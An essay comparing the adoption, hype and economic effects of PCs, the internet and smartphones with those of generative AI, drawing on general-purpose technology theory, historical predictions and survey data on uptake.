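# PCs, the Internet and Mobile Phones as a Guide to Forecasting the Effects of AI

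## General-purpose technologies, base rates and the three computing waves

Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones each spread from a small group of users to most homes and workplaces in rich countries. They changed what firms sell, how people work and how they spend their free time. Forecasters of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from these three cases. If AI resembles them, their history offers a first estimate of how fast people will adopt it, when it will raise productivity and which jobs it will change.

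Not everyone agrees that AI resembles these earlier technologies. Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, said in the interview *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going* that AI matters about as much as the internet or the mobile phone did, but no more. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives great weight to the possibility that AI will design better AI, and the history of the PC offers little help in judging that. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose view is much closer to Evans's, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the two outlooks rest on such different ideas of cause and effect that a compromise between them risks contradicting itself. They advise treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, a term from economics with a fairly exact meaning.

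### What makes a technology general-purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) gave the usual definition of a general-purpose technology, which is one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. The last trait links the incentives of makers and users. A chip maker earns more from a faster chip if software firms write programs that need it, and software firms have more reason to write those programs if they expect faster chips. Vannuccini and Prytkova's *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?* (2021) describes this as a coordination game in which the technology stalls if each side waits for the other.

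These traits matter to forecasters because they determine how long a technology raises growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the light bulb. Suppose, with invented figures, that good lighting raises output per hour by 5 percent and that workplaces take ten years to install it. Productivity grows about half a percentage point a year faster for a decade. Growth then returns to its old rate, although the level of productivity stays 5 percent higher than it would have been. The electric dynamo did more because it let factory owners redesign production. Instead of driving their machines from a central source of power through shafts and belts, they could give each machine its own motor and lay out the floor in the order of the work. Each such redesign brings a one-time gain like the light bulb's, and a long series of overlapping gains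 keeps growth up. If the core technology also improves, the productivity level at which the gains run out keeps rising.

### Five candidates

Studies disagree about whether even electricity is a general-purpose technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expand the definition to six characteristics, including the absence of close substitutes, and electricity meets all six. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas reached the opposite conclusion in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004). They scored patents from the 1920s for generality, which is high when the later patents citing a patent come from many industries. Electrical patents scored lower than chemical ones and drew fewer citations.

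Bekar and colleagues reply that citations follow the habits of patent law and are a poor guide to which technologies depend on which. The inventor of a washing machine does not cite electricity, and the more ordinary a technology becomes, the less reason anyone has to mention it. This seems right, and it removes the grounds for finding that electricity does not qualify, but it leaves the field without an agreed measure. Petralia (2018) concluded from such studies that either no technology meets the criteria or the measures are wrong. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) uses patent data differently and finds that electricity does qualify.

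It is hard to decide whether to test the PC or the computer as the general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues give sixteen examples of general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and they list "computer" rather than the PC. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no identifiable moment at which it changed. The PC arrived in the later part of that interval. A reasonable reading is that the PC was a stage in the computer's development as a general-purpose technology, and gave it much of the breadth it had lacked by putting a cheap machine on ordinary desks.

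The internet has its own entry on the list, and few dispute its place. It began with narrow uses, and Bekar and colleagues consider its later breadth a surprise. It indirectly affected industries with no obvious link to networking. Evans (2026) points out in *AI eats the world* that expensive physical distribution had protected record companies, newspapers and shops from competition, and that the internet removed that cost.

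The smartphone's absence from the list proves little, because Baily and colleagues adapted the list from a 2005 book, published two years before the iPhone came out. In *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, Bresnahan, working with Jason Davis and Pai-Ling Yin, found the pattern he would have expected, in which an industry does not know even the main uses of its product at the start. But they also credit the success of mobile platforms to a recombination of existing information technologies. The smartphone is a borderline case on the test of close substitutes, since a laptop can do most of what a phone does for banking or email but is nearly useless for hailing a car from a street corner.

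Baily and colleagues tested generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code, images or actions on request, against each trait. Adoption was the hardest to judge, because the US Census Bureau found about 9 percent of firms using AI and the consultancy McKinsey found 72 percent. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the surveys were done. The Census Bureau asked a representative sample, which included few large corporations, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. McKinsey asked mainly large firms whether they used it in any business function at all. The evidence that generative AI leads to further inventions included programming assistants and software that turns a doctor's dictation into clinical notes. The evidence of improvement was that the cost of training a model of a given size had halved roughly every eight months through 2024.

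They concluded that generative AI qualifies. They also classed it as an "invention of a method of invention", like the compound microscope, because it makes research more efficient. A year later, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to have all three characteristics, though most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

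Vannuccini and Prytkova called it premature to label AI a general-purpose technology, partly because each neural network of the time did one job, such as recognising images or playing a game. ChatGPT has made that objection out of date. Another of their arguments still holds, and they develop it in the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence’s new clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2024). They argue that AI combines algorithms, computing hardware and data, and so looks more like an infrastructure than a single technology. They prefer the term "large technical system". The description is fair, but the historian Thomas Hughes developed that idea by studying the growth of electricity grids. Electricity is also a standard example of a general-purpose technology, so a technology can evidently be both.

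### Doubts about the category

The economic historian Alexander Field raises a deeper objection, that the category of general-purpose technologies may itself be of little use. He points out that the cotton gin had one purpose but large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but almost no effect on productivity. He doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for lessons from one to apply to another. Bekar and colleagues, who set out his criticisms at length, reply that all useful categories have blurred edges (economists speak of monopolies and oligopolies without agreeing where one ends), and that the felt-tipped pen fails their test because it has close substitutes.

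To keep the category of general-purpose technologies coherent, however, its defenders leave any effect on the wider economy out of the definition. They include lasers, for example, although lasers fitted so easily into existing industries that they caused no great upheaval. The newer formal theories also don't imply that productivity must first slow and then surge. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electricity.

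If AI is a general-purpose technology, large and lasting effects are plausible, but the label alone is not enough to predict their size or timing. Any list of past examples is also drawn up partly in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues note that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential but never became efficient enough to spread. Forecasters who want numbers have to get them from the record of particular cases.

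### Base rates and the outside view

Suppose a household wants to know how long a kitchen extension will take. The builder allows two weeks for the foundations, three for the walls and so on, and arrives at ten weeks. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case at hand. A neighbour looks instead at the last eight extensions on the street, which took sixteen weeks on average, with only one finished within ten. This is the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The eight extensions are the reference class, and the sixteen-week average and the one-in-eight chance of finishing within ten weeks are both base rates. The household can start from either base rate, and may reasonably shorten its estimate if its own builder already has all the bricks on site.

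Choosing the reference class is awkward. The neighbour could defensibly count all extensions on the street or only those by the same builder, and the two choices may give different answers.

People who look to history for guidance on AI disagree about which cases to use. Evans takes his from computing, where he sees a new platform reshape the industry every ten to fifteen years. The summary on Farnam Street's podcast page *Benedict Evans* describes AI as the biggest change since the iPhone, not as the new electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, and The Economist, in *The AI boom*, also include steam and electricity, and both conclude from this longer history that even powerful technologies take time to pay off. Both reference classes contain only a handful of cases.

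In his slides, Evans says every question about AI has one of two answers: that nobody knows, or to ask what happened "the last time that everything changed". The second answer is the outside view. But he also gives a good inside-view reason for caution. Evans (2025) says in *AI Eats the World* that with PCs, the web and smartphones, the industry knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year, but it does not know how much better large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could get.

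In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, took the inside view in an essay on what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he has conceded this. One essay by one forecaster is weak evidence, but it suggests that past cases may be more useful for judging what people and firms will do with a technology than for judging what the technology will be able to do.

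### When each wave began

Comparing AI with earlier waves at the same age requires a starting date for each. The commercial launch is a better starting date than the invention, because most of these technologies existed for years before the public could buy them.

Apple, Commodore and Tandy began selling the first mass-market PCs, which came ready-assembled, in 1977. IBM followed in August 1981 with the model that made the PC standard office equipment. American researchers began exchanging data over a forerunner of the internet in 1969, long before the internet wave. Tim Berners-Lee, at the physics laboratory CERN, opened the World Wide Web to outsiders in August 1991. In 1995 the US National Science Foundation retired its backbone network, which ended the last restrictions on commercial traffic.

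Mobile phones have two plausible start dates, 1983 and 2007. In October 1983 a commercial cellular network opened in Chicago, and that same year US regulators approved Motorola's first handheld phone for the public. Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and added the App Store, which let outside developers sell programs for it, in 2008. Generative AI has the clearest start date, November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and let anyone use a model by typing a question. Before then, as Baily and colleagues recount, people reached these models through their own programs or a website for developers.

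Dating the PC from 1977, the web from 1991, the smartphone from 2007 and generative AI from 2022 puts the waves fourteen to sixteen years apart, close to Evans's interval. The pattern disappears if the mobile wave is dated from 1983, when the mobile phone arrived. The start dates also affect every comparison of the technologies at the same age. Generative AI turned four at the end of November 2026, an age the smartphone reached in 2011. The PC reached it in 1981 or 1985, depending on whether it is dated from 1977 or 1981, and the web in 1995 or 1999, depending on whether it is dated from 1991 or 1995.

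### AI in December 2026

The leading AI systems now write and test software, produce images and work through long assignments with little supervision. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do original research. Carollo and colleagues give the example of the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. Evans estimated that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in May 2026, and that about 5 percent of them paid.

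## How PCs, the internet and mobile phones were described when they were new

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. People had already made comparisons on that scale about the PC, the internet and the iPhone, and others had dismissed all three. Both the claims and the dismissals matter to a forecaster, because a common reply to large claims about AI is that people said the same thing last time.

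### The PC in 1983

In its issue of 3 January 1983, Time magazine chose the computer instead of a Man of the Year. The cover story, Otto Friedrich's *The Computer Moves In* (1983), compared the PC to electric light and the petrol engine, both then about a century old. Sales gave some grounds for excitement. They had roughly doubled in each of the previous two years, from 724,000 machines in 1980 to an estimated 2.8 million in 1982. In a telephone poll of about a thousand voters, nearly 80 percent expected home computers to become as common as televisions or dishwashers in the fairly near future.

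The specific forecasts in the story had mixed success. The highest estimates put 80 million PCs in use by the end of the century, and the true figure was well above that. Friedrich also reported that electronic messages could eventually make paper obsolete, which they haven't. The futurist Alvin Toffler expected families to work, learn and play around the computer in an "electronic cottage", and a vice president of the Continental Illinois bank said the only question was when. (He allowed no paper to be seen in his office, but admitted to keeping a few files in a drawer.)

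Working from home stayed unusual until the 2020 pandemic. Friedrich's own story included good evidence of why. About 73 percent of the people polled thought computers would let more people work at home, but only 31 percent said they would prefer to do so themselves. When the computer company Control Data tried it with 50 employees, some felt so cut off that the company began asking them to come in every week for lunch and meetings.

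Friedrich gave the doubters considerable space. Alan Kay, chief scientist at the games company Atari, said that software was becoming embarrassing and that a library was more useful than an information network. One menu-planning program could suggest ice cream as an appetizer. These were fair complaints about the products of 1982, and software firms had good reason to address them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected instead that enthusiasts came to see only the problems a computer could handle. The anarchist magazine Fifth Estate (1983) went further and named the sledgehammer its own tool of the year. Its writers feared the computer as an instrument of domination, so they must have thought it important.

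Friedrich typed the story on a fifteen-year-old Royal typewriter, according to Time's *A Letter From The Publisher* (1983). He also used the outside view to forecast how soon there would be a computer on every desk. He wrote that new technologies had generally taken at least twenty years to establish themselves, so this would not happen very soon, "if ever." Twenty years turned out to be a good guide. The "if ever" was wrong, and his base rate didn't support it, because the rate came from technologies that had established themselves.

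### The internet from 1993 to 1998

In the first issue of Wired, in January 1993, co-founder Louis Rossetto wrote about "the digital revolution" and announced social changes "so profound their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire". The passage, which is in Elon University's database of early predictions, does not mention the internet, although people now often read it as a claim about the internet.

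In *What Are We Doing On-Line?*, a discussion published in Harper's Magazine in August 1995, John Perry Barlow called the spread of networked computers "the most transforming technological event since the capture of fire", though he did not promise that it would make life better. Barlow, who had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said he had once thought it was only the biggest thing since Gutenberg but had decided he needed to go back farther.

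His opponents in the discussion hardly disputed the size of the change. The writer Mark Slouka objected to the word "inevitable" because he thought people should still be debating the question. Sven Birkerts, a critic who worked on a typewriter and had no computer, had ended his latest book with the words "Refuse it". Neither was predicting that the internet would fail, so its success does not prove them wrong.

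Bill Gates made a much smaller claim in "The Internet Tidal Wave", a memo he sent to Microsoft's staff on 26 May 1995 (reprinted in Petri's *20 Years Later*). He called the internet the most important single development since the IBM PC of 1981, and more important than the graphical user interface, which had replaced typed commands with windows and pictures. This claim only compares developments in one industry over fourteen years, and a reader can check it. Gates also predicted cheap communication for most businesses and homes within a decade, which was about right for the United States. Fortune (2023) describes the memo as a plan for total domination of the new technology. Gates did have a commercial interest, but he was deciding where to put his own company's effort, and exaggerating the internet's importance would have hurt his business.

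The best-known dismissal came three months before the memo, when Newsweek published Clifford Stoll's "The Internet? Bah!" on 27 February 1995 (Poynter, 2015). Stoll was an astronomer who had been online for two decades. Websites have since given his article stronger titles, such as "Why the Internet Will Fail" in the heading of The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*. Stoll's own claims were narrower. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no network would change the way government works. He also scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

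In a passage on shopping that Hasnain quotes in *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana*, Stoll pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He also wrote that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. This was a reasonable description of early 1995, but he was wrong to treat the defects as permanent, because anyone who fixed them stood to make a great deal of money. In a newspaper column that year, also in the Elon University database, Gates wrote that the internet had shortcomings but that they would be overcome.

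Stoll was more accurate about how people would behave. In an excerpt in Gizmodo's *The Internet?*, he compared the network to citizens band radio, with its harassment and anonymous threats, and observed that when nearly everyone shouts, few listen. He also complained that without editors or reviewers, nobody could tell which information to ignore.

The economist Paul Krugman predicted in June 1998 that by 2005 or so the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. The quotation is genuine, but its source is often misreported. Mises Wire places it in Time, while Snopes traces it to the technology magazine Red Herring. The article is titled "Why most economists' predictions are wrong" on an archived copy of the magazine's site and "Future imperfect" in Krugman's own list of his writings.

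Krugman based his argument on Metcalfe's law, which he described as the rule that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and a hundred users can form 4,950. He thought people would soon see the flaw in drawing large conclusions from this, because "most people have nothing to say to each other!" Most pairs of internet users never do exchange a word, but a connection is useful if it gives someone even a few dozen people or websites worth reaching, and a larger network is more likely to include them.

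BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives Krugman no credit for saying that people would have little to say, but defends his comparison of the internet with the fax machine as a claim about the economy. The other forecasts in Krugman's article did poorly. He predicted that productivity growth would fall and inflation would rise above 4 percent, but neither happened (Econlib, 2010). Krugman later admitted that he had been wrong to doubt a coming productivity boom (quoted in Econlib, 2014).

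Krugman, like Friedrich, had started from the outside view. According to the account that Snopes quotes, his article argued that many predictions fail because they overestimate the effect of future technologies. That may well be true of most technologies, but it didn't show whether the internet was an exception. An early rebuttal, the May 2000 mailing-list message *Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, was no sounder. It said that the market value of Cisco, which made network equipment, must exceed that of the world's whole fax industry. But Cisco's shares were then near the top of the dot-com bubble, and they lost most of their value over the next two years.

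### The iPhone in 2007 and 2008

Steve Jobs called the iPhone "revolutionary and magical" in Apple's (2007) launch announcement and said it was five years ahead of any other mobile phone. On stage, he introduced it as one of the rare products that change everything (reprinted in Poynter, 2015). He was right that it would matter, but the announcement gave readers little idea why. The features it described were more modest, including voicemail that owners could play in any order, album covers they could flick through, and web pages they could zoom in on. It did not mention programs from outside developers, which Apple did not allow until the following year and which now account for much of what people do with a phone.

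In March 2008 John Doerr of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins announced a $100 million fund for companies writing iPhone software, and said the phone was "bigger than the personal computer". Fortune's *The iPhone gets a $100 million iFund* (2008) called this typical Silicon Valley hyperbole. A sceptical post on om.co, *Does iPhone Need The iFund?*, asked whether the firm was making up for having missed the chance to invest in Facebook, and how its earlier fund for the Java programming language had performed.

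These were good reasons to discount Doerr's word, but they weren't evidence about the phone itself. He was right if "bigger" means owned by more people, since people now buy several times as many smartphones as PCs each year.

### Which kinds of forecast held up

A few entries by prominent writers in Elon University's collection cannot give a success rate, but they do show which kinds of forecast were easier to get right. Forecasts of the general direction did well. Elon University reports that Jane Metcalfe, Wired's other founder, told the New York Times in 1994 that the digital revolution was no fad. Gates's forecast that the technical shortcomings would go away also did well. Barlow had written in a magazine that within five years everyone reading his words would have an e-mail address, except determined Luddites. Birkerts read this prediction back to him in the Harper's discussion, and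 it turned out more or less right. It was easier to get right because it covered only that magazine's readers.

Forecasts that something would never happen did badly when the obstacle was technical. In another entry at Elon University, Stoll dismisses the idea of a library with all its books on a computer, saying that the books are not all digitised and "never will be". Libraries and companies have since scanned tens of millions of books, which is enough to defeat his point, though he is still strictly right that not all are digitised. A forecast he made about demand, that extra bandwidth would bring more people moving larger files, did better. Forecasts of when an existing institution would end also tended to be too early. The novelist Michael Crichton wrote in Wired in 1993 that the mass media as people knew them would be gone within ten years.

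Enthusiasts' worst predictions were about how people would treat each other. According to Elon University, Barlow wrote in 1991 that tolerance, respect for privacy and a willingness to see others as more than potential customers "should survive" the move online, though he may have meant this more as a hope than a prediction. The largest internet companies went on to make their money by collecting personal data and selling advertising. Barlow judged the network's importance well but was wrong about how people would behave on it, and Stoll did roughly the reverse. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on AI had the same weakness as Barlow's forecasts.

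### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People who call a technology unprecedented may mean that it does a new kind of thing, that it spreads or improves faster than earlier technologies did, or that its scale is new. A technology can easily be unprecedented in only one of these ways.

Of the three earlier technologies, the internet had the best claim to be something fundamentally new. Harper's compared it with television, which also has people staring at glowing screens and sharing experiences over long distances, but noted that the internet was decentralised, interactive and built on the written word. No earlier medium had combined those traits for a mass public. The PC had a weaker claim, because large organisations had already been using mainframe computers to calculate and keep records for 25 years. Its novelty was that individuals could own and control the machine. The AI researcher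 Marvin Minsky told Time that it had put professionals' tools into the hands of the public. Apple presented the iPhone as a combination of three existing products, and the phone's more original uses came later.

Evans gives a good reason to think generative AI is new in kind. Older software could automate whatever a programmer could describe in logical steps. Generative AI can also do tasks that nobody knows how to describe that way, if there is enough training data or an easy way to check the results.

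Claims that these technologies spread unusually fast are often weaker than they sound. The PC took more than twenty years to reach half of American homes, whereas television went from about one home in ten to nearly nine in ten during the 1950s. The internet spread faster than the PC but no faster than television. The claim is strongest for mobile phones, because no earlier device had reached billions of people so quickly.

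The belief that technical progress is speeding up without precedent is older than computing. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal output doubled to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The size of a technology wave depends on what one counts. Mobile phones had more users than anything before them, but AI has already passed the earlier computing waves in investment. Evans puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at about $700 billion for 2026, compared with some $300 billion a year for the world's telecoms industry. The oil and gas industry spends about $1 trillion, so the sum is unprecedented for computing companies but not for industry in general. The planned spending also reflects what the companies expect from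 AI, which may differ from what they get.

The comparisons with fire made by Rossetto, Barlow and Pichai are claims about size in its loosest sense, the total effect on human life. Nobody has proposed a way to measure that effect, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

### Technologies that people hailed and then forgot

The examples so far all come from technologies that succeeded, which makes the enthusiasts look better than they were. In January 2001 a book proposal leaked about a secret invention code-named Ginger, which turned out to be the Segway, a two-wheeled, self-balancing electric vehicle. The proposal included assessments from Steve Jobs and John Doerr. Time reported that Jobs thought the invention was as big a deal as the PC, and that Doerr, who had money in it, thought it might be bigger than the internet. Both statements reached the public second-hand, in paraphrase.

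Dean Kamen, who invented the Segway, said it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. John Doerr, an investor in the company, predicted that it would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company before it. The company built a factory designed to make 40,000 Segways a month. Fortune (2020) reported that it had sold about 140,000 by the time production ended in 2020, a total the factory was designed to make in three and a half months.

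Supporters of the Segway cited past technologies much as supporters of AI do now. When critics said that $3,000 was a lot to pay for a scooter, Doerr pointed out that the first PCs had cost $3,000 to $5,000. Jeff Bezos recalled that nobody had known at first whether people would buy books online. Both remarks were true, but they showed only that an expensive or untested product can succeed. Bezos also asked a more useful question about the Segway itself, which was whether there was any distance, too long to walk but too short to drive, for which it would be the best choice. IEEE Spectrum gives much of the answer, which is that the Segway couldn't replace a car, was much slower than a bicycle, and was expensive.

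Even sceptics misjudged the Segway. Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel, whom Time described as a sceptic to the bone, rode one and called it gorgeous. He thought the corporate market was almost unlimited but warned that consumers would be harder to win.

A more recent case is the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that Mark Zuckerberg presented as the successor to the mobile internet when he renamed Facebook as Meta in October 2021. It has come nowhere near that. Generative AI is already past the point at which the Segway failed. We know this because hundreds of millions of people use it every week, and the praise for it adds very little to that evidence.

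### What "they said that last time" can prove

One of Evans's slides from May 2026 shows a row of platforms from the mainframe to generative AI, under the words "'This is totally different' - just like the last time". He tells 25-year-olds that all of these platforms looked totally different when they were new. He does not conclude from this that AI will be no larger than the others. In his November 2025 slides, he says that people who call a boom different are generally right, and that the boom can still be a bubble.

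Bayes' rule shows how much the repetition of such claims should count. The rule says that evidence should change a belief only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Imagine 1,000 technologies that catch on widely, of which 100 turn out to be larger than any earlier wave, so that the starting probability, or prior, is 10 percent. Suppose that people call a larger wave unprecedented with probability 0.99 and an ordinary wave with probability 0.95. These figures are invented, but the record above suggests that the second should be high. People would then make the claim about 99 of the larger waves and 855 of the 900 ordinary ones. The probability that a wave is larger, given that people have made the claim about it, is

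(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.099 / 0.954, or about 10.4 percent.

The claim that a new technology is unprecedented raises the probability by less than half a percentage point, so it adds almost nothing to an enthusiast's case. Sceptics can point out that people said the same about the PC, but that is only a reason to set the 0.95 high and so ignore the claim, not to go below the 10 percent. It would be more informative if nobody called a new technology unprecedented. On the same figures, only one in 46 such technologies, or about 2 percent, would be a larger wave.

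The prior of 10 percent has to come from somewhere else, and much of the disagreement about AI is about the prior. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about how technology has developed in the past, and less about technical facts. That seems true of many of the arguments, though a forecaster can still learn from what AI systems do.

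Testimony from observers with nothing to sell should also count for more than a sales pitch. Suppose such observers would call a larger wave unprecedented with probability 0.6 and an ordinary one with probability 0.3. If they called AI unprecedented, the same 10 percent prior that AI is a larger wave would rise to about 18 percent, and the odds would still be more than four to one that AI was an ordinary wave.

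## How fast each technology was taken up

Uptake is a more reliable basis for comparison than the claims people made at each launch, because forecasters can count users. Surveys show that, by the usual measure, Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the PC or the internet. The same surveys show that most users do rather little with it, so people who think AI is moving fast and people who think it is moving slowly can both cite accurate figures.

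### Access, adoption, intensity and diffusion

People have access to a technology if they could start using it without much trouble. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use it, however rarely. Intensity of use is how often, for how long and for how many tasks adopters use it. Diffusion includes all three, as well as the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work.

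Access to a technology is easy to confuse with adoption. Meta has built its AI assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and has claimed a billion monthly users for it. The research group Epoch AI points out in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) that some of those people may have triggered it once by accident.

A South Korean survey shows how widely measures of AI use and its effects can differ. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5 percent had used generative AI at some point, 51.8 percent had used it for their job, and 37.4 percent had used it for their job in the past week. Those who had used it in the past week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, though for about half of them the change was close to zero. Averaged over all workers, including non-users,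 the saving was 1.4 percent, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week.

### The PC, the internet and generative AI at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. In October 1984 the US government began asking people in its monthly labour survey whether they used a computer for their job or at home. It repeated the questions over the next two decades and added one about the internet in 2001. Bick and colleagues copied the wording, replaced "computer" with "generative AI", and surveyed more than 10,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They also copied the government's questions about jobs and pay so that they could check their sample against the official one and weight it to match.

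The economists measure time from each technology's first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic, and ChatGPT for generative AI. The figures below count anyone who used the technology, at work or elsewhere. The last figure comes from a later wave of the same survey, which they describe in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

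| Technology | Clock starts | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | August 1981 | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | April 1995 | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | 40% after 2 years | 62% after 3½ years |

An online survey may attract people who like technology, so Bick and colleagues looked for outside checks. The best was a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues got 29 percent some months later, which suggests that their online sample was not badly skewed.

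AI's early lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, about the same as the 25 percent who used a computer at work in 1984. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for the PC.

The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that AI was spreading faster than the PC at work too, and revises its estimate of overall adoption in late 2024 from about 40 percent to 45 percent. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used AI for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed. Overall adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series that Bick, Blandin and Deming publish. That rise is as large as any since the series began in 2024.

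Bick and colleagues compared AI only with the PC and the internet. Epoch AI's comparison includes smartphones but covers only Americans aged 65 and over. When it polled them in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, about 34 percent had used an AI service in the past week. A similar share of that age group was online in 2007, twelve years after the internet opened to commerce, and owned smartphones in 2015 or 2016, eight or nine years after the iPhone came out. Owning a phone is a bigger commitment than trying a chatbot once in a week, so the comparison somewhat overstates how quickly AI was taken up relative to smartphones.

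### Where the clock starts

The comparison depends a good deal on which product is counted as each technology's first. Bick and colleagues say they chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. If we count from the ready-made machines of 1977, the PC took seven years to reach a quarter of American workers, and AI use at work was well ahead of PC use from the start.

Moving AI's start date earlier has the opposite effect. OpenAI gave developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020. Counting from then, generative AI was more than four years old when 27 percent of workers were using it, and the PC, at 25 percent after three years, was arguably ahead. AI's lead over the internet also shrinks, because AI would have taken nearly six years to reach 60 percent of adults, compared with about seven for the internet, counting from 1995. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer,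 the design these models are based on, AI was seven years old at 40 to 45 percent and was behind the internet.

In a note to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, its analysis of adoption, Epoch AI makes a fair case against these earlier start dates for AI. Language models before about 2020 were much less useful, and it is hard to say who was "using" transformers when Google had put them inside its search engine. The technologies should also be dated in the same way. If AI is dated from a research paper, the internet should be dated from the research network of 1969, and AI was then taken up much faster. AI is also the fastest if it, the PC and the internet are all dated from their commercial launches, though its lead over the PC at work is the result that depends most on the dates chosen.

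### A forecast from household technologies

Epoch AI also used a much longer record to estimate what a forecaster would have predicted for ChatGPT. Using a well-known chart, it calculated how long technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens took to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of American households. Later technologies generally spread faster. The fitted time to reach 70 percent of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives a prediction of about 8 years for ChatGPT to reach 10 percent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent.

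ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10 percent of Americans and about six more months to reach 30 percent, so the base rate was wrong by a factor of four.

Some of that error comes from the method. Epoch AI kept only technologies that had reached all four thresholds, which excluded the internet because the chart's data ended in 2005, before internet use reached 70 percent. The line for the first 10 percent is also nearly flat, so the 8-year prediction is essentially an average of past cases. Epoch AI also had to estimate American users from the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. That estimate probably did not exaggerate AI's speed, since Bick and colleagues asked people directly and found that 19 percent of working-age adults had used ChatGPT in the previous week in late 2024, well above Epoch AI's 10 percent for about the same time.

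A larger problem is that the chart counts households that had bought or installed something, whereas most people use ChatGPT for free. Epoch AI reports that only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025, and Evans's estimate for May 2026 was the same. If that share held in the United States, about 3 percent of working-age adults would be paying customers, and AI would still be short of the first threshold after three and a half years. Counting only paying customers greatly understates how many people use AI, but the low count suggests that the forecast failed largely because people could start using AI for free. A trend based on purchases of goods such as refrigerators could not have shown this.

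### Across countries and levels of schooling

Most earlier technologies arrived late outside the United States. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimates how long after its invention each technology came into use in each country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. In the paper's working version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) noted that lags began to shorten long before digital technology, so computers cannot be the only cause.

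These lags also depend on the starting date. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) cites a follow-up study that found average lags of 130 years for spindles, dated from 1779, and 6 years for the internet, dated from 1983. The post briefly raises the question of whether 1983 is right. Counting from the network of 1969 would make the internet's lag 20 years.

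The follow-up study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), separates when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used. On a graph of a country's telephone use by year, late arrival moves the whole curve to the right, while light use moves it down. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the analysis with 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found that the arrival lag had fallen from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still used technologies only 53 percent as intensively as rich ones, although the gap shows signs of narrowing for the newest technologies.

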